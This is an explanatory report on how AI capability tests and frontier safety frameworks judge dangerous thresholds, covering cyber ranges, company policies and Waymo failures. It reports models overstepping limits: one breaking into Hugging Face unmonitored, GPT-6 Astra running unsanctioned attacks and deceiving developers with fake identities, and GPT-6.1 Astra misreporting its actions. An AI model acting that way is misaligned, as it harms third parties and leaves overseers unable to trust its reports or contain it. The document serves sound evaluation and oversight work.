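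Success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models still struggled with the later stages. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that, partly for this reason, models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

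A reader who saw only the 60% might have been too worried in 2025, because a high average over the parts does not mean that a model can complete the whole task. That reader could later become too relaxed, because with the early stages mostly solved, a modest improvement at the later ones could do more to make replication possible than the whole rise from 5% to 60% did.

The reassurance also applied only to a model acting alone. System administrators routinely copy software onto new computers and keep it running, so an accomplice with ordinary technical skills could have supplied the later stages. People already make copies of models that anyone can download.

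These results predate all 2026 models. AISI's hacking tests suggest that models have since become much better at gaining control of other people's computers. The tests do not show whether a model could keep that control for weeks while someone tried to remove it.

### Testing the whole chain

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model attacks from start to finish. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

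The result shows why evaluators should not simply multiply averages. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, which is close to Q's 70% per step. If 69% were its chance of passing each step independently, the model would finish all 32 about once in 160,000 attempts.

That calculation goes wrong because a model that gets stuck at step 15 never attempts the remaining 17, yet all 17 count as failures in the average. If every run ends at the first failed step and all steps are equally hard, an average of 22 completed steps implies a success rate of about 97.6% per step. A model with that rate would finish all 32 steps in 46% of runs, which is consistent with 3 successes in 10.

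The next best model in April, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. By the same reasoning, it succeeded at about 95.3% of the steps it attempted and should have finished about two runs in ten, but it finished none. This could easily be bad luck, since a model with that success rate would finish none about 9% of the time, or there may have been one step that it could hardly ever do.

The ten-step example has a related weakness because it assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose Q completes all ten steps on seven networks out of ten and none on the other three. It still averages 70% per step, but it finishes 70% of the time instead of 2.8%. If it fails at exactly three steps in every run, a different three each time, it also averages 70% but never finishes. Only complete runs can show which of these three cases is closest to Q's actual behavior.

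Complete runs have their own drawback, because one failure can hide how the model would do on later steps. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network part of "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment, nobody learned how good it was at the industrial part. An evaluator could find out by starting the model just after the point where it got stuck. This would also show what the model could do for someone able to get it past that point.

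A model may also miss a step only because the evaluator stopped the run too soon. Runs on The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

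### A network with no planned way in

The designers of the first two ranges deliberately included a route that an attacker could follow, but "Zero Energy", the harder range on which AISI reported in December 2026, had no such planned route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and received no instructions on how to do it.

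GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 78%.

The typical successful run was also cheap. Zorz gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. DeepMind's framework calls for figures like these, although a full comparison would also need to include what the same attack would cost a team of human experts.

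Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore describe what the models are able to do, and a member of the public using the released versions would probably get less help.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
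- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. They therefore started with a better position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, as most organizations now do.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A 15-hour run gives a security team a long time to notice the attack, and if the team cuts off the attacker, the model's skill at the remaining steps does not matter. However, AISI thought better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

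The misconfigured router is also evidence against relying on a list of steps. AISI had expected an attacker to break into the outer systems first, so an evaluator might have concluded that a model without that ability could not get any further. But the network's designers had overlooked a way around that step. In the ten-step example, if P finds a way around its missing step half the time, it finishes 19% of its attempts. Real company networks have been changed by many people over many years, so they are likely to contain more such mistakes than one that experts have just built.

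### How long has a missing step lasted?

For Cooling Tower, that protection lasted about a month. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had failed the range, and in May that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company's model had reached the level that was new in April. A developer relying on the April result for Cooling Tower would have needed to repeat the test for the newer version, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

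Failures on Zero Energy never reassured the public, because AISI reported the first failures and the first successes together. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the range and that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for some time. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September, which suggests that only about three months separated a model that always failed from one that always succeeded.

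Other gaps have lasted longer. No model could complete AISI's expert-level security challenges before April 2025, and it took another year for a model to reach 73%. Neither of the OpenAI models that Irregular tested had solved an elite challenge by September 2026. These examples may also overstate how quickly gaps close, since people pay more attention to a test that a model has just passed than to one that models keep failing. But they all involve skills that developers can improve by training a better model, and for such skills a gap of a year now seems long.

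If a company needs six months to develop safeguards against a certain kind of attack, and its models remain unable to do a missing step for only one to three months, it has to begin while its models still fail. It should start when a model lacks only one or two steps, even if the model has never completed an attack. The company should also test each new version separately on the missing steps, because attacks will keep failing until the model can do them.

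A step may last longer as a barrier if it requires something other than skill. For example, a model that gets better at biology still does not give its user a laboratory. Defenders can also add such steps. A bank might require an employee to approve every large transfer in person, and better hacking alone would not let a model give that approval. The model could still try to persuade the employee to approve the transfer, and AISI has found that models become more persuasive as they get larger.

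## How do frontier safety frameworks decide that a threshold has been crossed?

AI companies decide this mostly by judgment. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It describes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. The companies run many tests, but at the leading ones no single score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Senior staff decide by weighing the scores, expert demonstrations and written arguments.

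METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, defines four thresholds in words:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
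- New chemical and biological weapons: a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- Sabotage: people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and these systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way that nobody can reverse.
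- Automated research: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The sabotage threshold depends on whether the damage can be undone. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. If a model tampers with the training of its successor and someone catches it, the company can discard the successor and train another. If nobody notices, the company may deploy the flawed successor. The threshold has little to do with how often the model makes mistakes in its ordinary work and much more to do with how people use it, because a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access.

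Anthropic's automated-research threshold defines "dramatic" acceleration as doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9). The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the acceleration.

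Anthropic revised this definition in July to settle a difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate, because two years of 3-fold progress (3 × 3 = 9) now take one year. Anthropic still would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall trend has not sped up and might just continue. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. A critic could reply that models able to do so much research would be dangerous if stolen, whatever the trend.

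Anthropic does not list the tests that will decide whether a threshold has been crossed, because it says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause the harm in question. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

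### What Anthropic used to fix in advance

Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests chosen beforehand. For example, the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, set a numerical threshold for autonomy. A model crossed it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least 10% of attempts.

This trigger was a number, but it depended on how many tasks a model could sometimes complete, not on its average success rate. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on six of ten tasks and never on the other four would average 6% and cross the threshold. Another that always succeeded on four of the tasks and never on the other six would average 40% and not cross it. The rule counted occasional success on a task as proof of ability, which is appropriate in a test of dangerous capability.

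The old policy also required a safety margin, measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic was supposed to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the tests were supposed to trigger a warning while the model was still at least sixfold below the threshold. A model that fell just short of the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold.

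In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests and the sixfold margin, and raised the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, that testing every three months had put frequency ahead of quality, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin.

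By February 2026 the remaining thresholds were hard to apply. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling it out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to publish such reports for models clearly beyond Opus 4.5.

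Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It had previously committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace. Crossing a threshold now has less certain consequences than it did in 2023, though Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

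### Risk reports as safety cases

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months in place of fixed tests. In its October 2025 pilot report on misalignment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

These reports resemble safety cases because they support a conclusion about risk with a chain of claims and evidence. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with what one would expect before testing, given earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned research model. It then presents Anthropic's findings from examining its models' behaviour.

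A reader can test such an argument only by examining each step. METR (2026) did this for the separate report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence that the model does not often fail in visible ways, but much weaker evidence about sabotage that nobody would notice.

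METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument for rating the risk from automated research as very low. METR saw some non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that the report did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic planned changes in response to the review process, and METR (2026) published an updated review to cover them. The rating could still be right, but a weak argument is a serious problem under a policy that relies on strong ones.

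Anthropic's second full report, in August, disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The investor site Webull reported that the company had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

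Anthropic again judged that its models had not reached the automated-research threshold, but it was less confident because the models had become too capable for its most concrete tests to be informative. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the models' abilities were growing faster than before, but less than twice as fast as they had before AI assistance. Another LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that Anthropic set out its misalignment argument more formally than its arguments about research and weapons.

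The weapons rating also changed. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its past assessment of the risk from known weapons. The earlier rating had therefore relied partly on a safeguard that was not working as Anthropic believed.

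The ratings are also hard to interpret because Anthropic attaches no probability to "very low" or "low", whereas aviation regulators attach probabilities to their severity classes. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a rise from "very low" to "low" means the risk of misalignment doubled or grew a hundredfold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the August report conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also found it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understood the reasoning that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought the company needed to deal with the risk in practice. OpenAI also selects risks by severity, but it includes cyberattacks.

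### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the version of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a kind of capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
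- It is measurable, meaning that tests can follow the capability closely.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It is net new, meaning that people could not already do the same harm, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the harm at once, or that nobody would have a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

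The last condition concerns whether people could recover from the harm. A slow decline in the quality of online information might do great damage and still not qualify, because people would have time to respond. OpenAI used these conditions to choose three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

The condition that a risk be measurable is different, because being hard to measure does not make a risk smaller. OpenAI put several other abilities, including deliberate underperformance in tests and self-replication, on a separate list for further research. It could therefore leave an irreversible harm off the main list because evaluators lack a good test for it.

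Each tracked category has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, so it did not have to prove that a model was dangerous before preparing safeguards.

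### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria, neither of which includes a success rate. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them, all without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

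OpenAI decided how to rate Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, in two steps. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model met the definition of Critical, a rating it had not given any model before.

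The first piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. But OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

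Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These demonstrations probably mattered more than the scores. A perfect score on known flaws shows that the test is too easy to measure the model's ability, and a high score on 20 new ones shows that the ability carries over. But the definition concerns unknown flaws, and a single working attack on a protected browser is direct evidence that a model can exploit them.

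The definition refers to "many" critical systems and to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI described expert-led assessments of one browser and one operating system. It still had to infer that the model would succeed on other systems and without guidance. The inference seems reasonable, and it errs toward caution, as a safety decision should. But a company that wanted to release a model without restrictions could have concluded from the same evidence that the threshold had not been crossed.

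OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating. The company must judge whether its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it decided that they did. It offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

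Between the two announcements, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One reason was that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The other was that, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do.

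### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its authorization and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI did not cancel the release because of a new capability (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

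Exceeding its authority is worse when an agent also misreports what it did, because damage that someone could often have undone after an accurate report may remain until it is too late to repair. A framework based only on the model's capabilities would not have distinguished GPT-6.1 from the version that OpenAI had just released.

But doing better than the previous version is a weak standard if that version was unsafe. In tests that OpenAI published on September 1, GPT-6 Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time when its safeguards were off. Four weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into their projects.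 It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes AISI's findings. He thinks OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1 and deserves some credit, but argues that it should not be making such decisions at all. A company loses customers by delaying a model, and its competitors may take advantage of the delay, so he wants governments to assess models before release.

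The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Early warning at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Google DeepMind gives scores a more definite role. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum abilities each would require. It calls these abilities critical capability levels. For each level, it runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold, a result that suggests a model might reach the level before the next round of tests.

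The alert triggers preparation and closer study but does not mean the model is dangerous. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached that level. The alert let the company prepare its response while the model was still below the level, which was also the purpose of Anthropic's old sixfold margin. In its current policy, Anthropic says only that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

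The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act's safety rules. Companies that follow it must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. When they look for further risks, they must consider factors including how quickly a harm could happen, whether it could set off others, and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

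Under the Code, each company defines its own tiers of risk in measurable terms and decides which tiers are acceptable, with a safety margin. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier it has already reached. This resembles Google DeepMind's early warning, except that the company has to forecast a date. The Code sets no common score or number of deaths for the tiers, so two companies could both follow it and place the same model in different tiers.

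### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the law. The framework takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

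| | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" (2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count under the law but not under OpenAI's own definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for even larger harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. Readers comparing two companies' statements that catastrophic risk is low need to know how each company defines "catastrophic".

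California's definition of a catastrophe also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". If a model contributed to 1,000 separate accidents that killed one person each, none of them would qualify, even though together they would kill 20 times as many people as the limit for one incident. The law focuses on large, sudden losses and leaves frequent small ones to other rules.

### How far are the results still averages?

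Under the frameworks, companies consider the kind of failure when they choose which risks to examine, as OpenAI's condition about irremediable harm and Anthropic's sabotage threshold show. They use several forms of evidence to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, depending on the threshold.

| Threshold | Main evidence | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomy (2024) | Half the tasks passed, at a success rate of 10% or more | Fixed score based on occasional successes |
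| Anthropic, sabotage (2026) | Claims about training, behaviour and monitoring | Reasoned argument |
| Anthropic, automated research (2026) | Speed of AI progress and its likely cause | Measured trend and argument |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber (2026) | Benchmarks and working attacks | Scores, demonstrated successes and judgment |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025) | Early-warning tests | Score that triggers closer study |

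Averages matter more once a company has accepted that a model is dangerous and has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten requests would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

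The calculation overstates the risk from the whole system, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts. It may also overstate the risk from repeated attempts, if the model consistently refuses the same requests. But the percentage does not show which requests got through. A rate of 91.5% might be good enough if they were all for help that a beginner could find in a textbook, but it would not be if one was for a working attack on a hospital's network.

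Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's tests, but how much that shows depends on how many tests there were. By the rule of three, even 300 tests without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of 1%, and AISI did see attacks in different situations. A company's safeguards would be much easier to judge if it reported the number of attempts and the worst single outcome next to each percentage.

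### Fixed triggers or judgment?

A fixed trigger is easy to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy set a three-month interval. A duty to make a strong argument can't be checked that exactly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, called Anthropic's 2024 revision a step backwards because it replaced precise thresholds with more qualitative ones. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic has changed how it defines its thresholds. A company may have good reasons for each revision, but if it revises a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders will have trouble believing that the threshold limits what the company does.

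People can also misjudge how capable a model is. OpenAI left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because its staff thought the model was less capable than it was. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since replaced that judgment with a rule requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI can apply the rule without predicting which of these models will misbehave.

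The argument against fixed triggers is that the numbers can be wrong too. If a policy had set its trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it would have depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. A company that cared only about staying below the trigger could choose whichever scoring rule gave a lower number.

A framework could instead set a limit on the risk itself, as aviation regulators do. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider this more principled but note that risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. They recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. There is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the accident records that aviation regulators had to work from.

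A fixed number is more useful for deciding when to start precautions than for declaring a model safe, because a company can easily drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI applied similar reasoning, without a number, in its August 7 announcement. It restricted Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was convinced that the model had reached that level.

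In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain unexpected abilities as they improve, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

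At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an argument is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

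## Should a rare catastrophe outweigh a good average?

In the opening example, system A fails on 500 of 10,000 requests and loses 1 unit each time. System B is more accurate, failing on only 100, but five of those failures are irreversible and lose 1,000 units each. Three common rules for weighing failures all rank A above B, but their rankings would differ from one another if B's five disasters caused smaller losses.

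One rule compares expected loss, which is 0.05 units per request for A and 0.51 for B. A stricter rule averages only the worst requests. In the worst 0.1%, or ten out of 10,000, A loses 1 unit each time, while B has five disasters and five ordinary failures, for an average loss of 500.5 units. International banking rules use a version of this measure, called expected shortfall, to set how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. A third rule sets a hard limit, such as one irreversible failure per 100,000 requests, which B exceeds with 50.

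| Rule | A | B | B if an irreversible failure loses only 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per request | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.035 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of requests | 1 | 500.5 | 25.5 |
| At most one irreversible failure per 100,000 requests | Passes | Barred | Barred |

In the right-hand column, B has the lower expected loss, but the other two rules still reject it. The break-even cost calculated at the start is 81 units, so the expected-loss result depends on a cost that someone has to choose.

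If a unit is an hour of staff time at $50, 81 units is about $4,000. A failure that kills someone costs far more on any reasonable estimate. When it weighs safety rules, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, or over 260,000 units. If the failure instead destroys an old draft that nobody can restore, the loss may be only $200, which would make B the better system. People will disagree about cases in between, such as a lost customer record.

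The other rules still require a choice. Under the worst-0.1% rule, B does worse whenever an irreversible failure costs more than 1 unit. If the evaluator averages the worst 2.5% instead, the break-even cost is 31 units, and for the worst 5% it is 81 again. A hard limit doesn't require assigning a cost to failures, but someone must decide which failures count as irreversible and how many to allow. A careless definition of "irreversible" would bar B for losing drafts. No amount of testing could verify a limit of zero, and even A would need about 300,000 requests without an irreversible failure to show that it meets the limit in the table.

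### Waymo's average

Driverless taxis are a good test of these rules because there is evidence about both their average performance and their failures in particular situations. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo's own published comparison estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it reports.

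| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo's crash figures come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

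Waymo's own staff did this analysis and wrote the early paper behind its method (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which covered the first 7.14 million miles. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data for others to check, and the differences are too large for a modest flaw in the method to explain. For example, Waymo raised the injury-crash figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

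The comparison has important gaps. It does not report deaths separately, because at the national rate there would be only about three deaths among human drivers over this distance, too few to compare. It also pools every version of the software since the service began, and it covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has not driven enough on freeways.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

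In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation based on one media report, which showed a Waymo car in Atlanta passing a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. American drivers must stop for such a bus because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo had given its whole fleet the fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars' software tries to avoid blocking buses. A new release that September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way, and drove on. The fault affected all 3,067 cars running the software and led to 12 citations but no collisions. Waymo updated every car in November and issued a formal recall in December. (A recall of this kind is a software update with a public filing, and no car has to go back to a garage.)

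Human error was another reason the violations continued. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB also counted five human drivers who passed the same bus.

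Austin's school district recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March.

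Floods have been a problem for real taxis too, not just the imaginary one described earlier. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in Texas slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but did not stop. The company recalled up to 3,791 cars, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo made its first operational changes on the day of the incident, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA.

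Failures at roadworks have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo took its cars off the affected freeways, updated the software and returned in late June. In the autumn, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101.

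California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company must show its cars can handle roadworks and emergency scenes before they return. Waymo also paused freeway driving elsewhere. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

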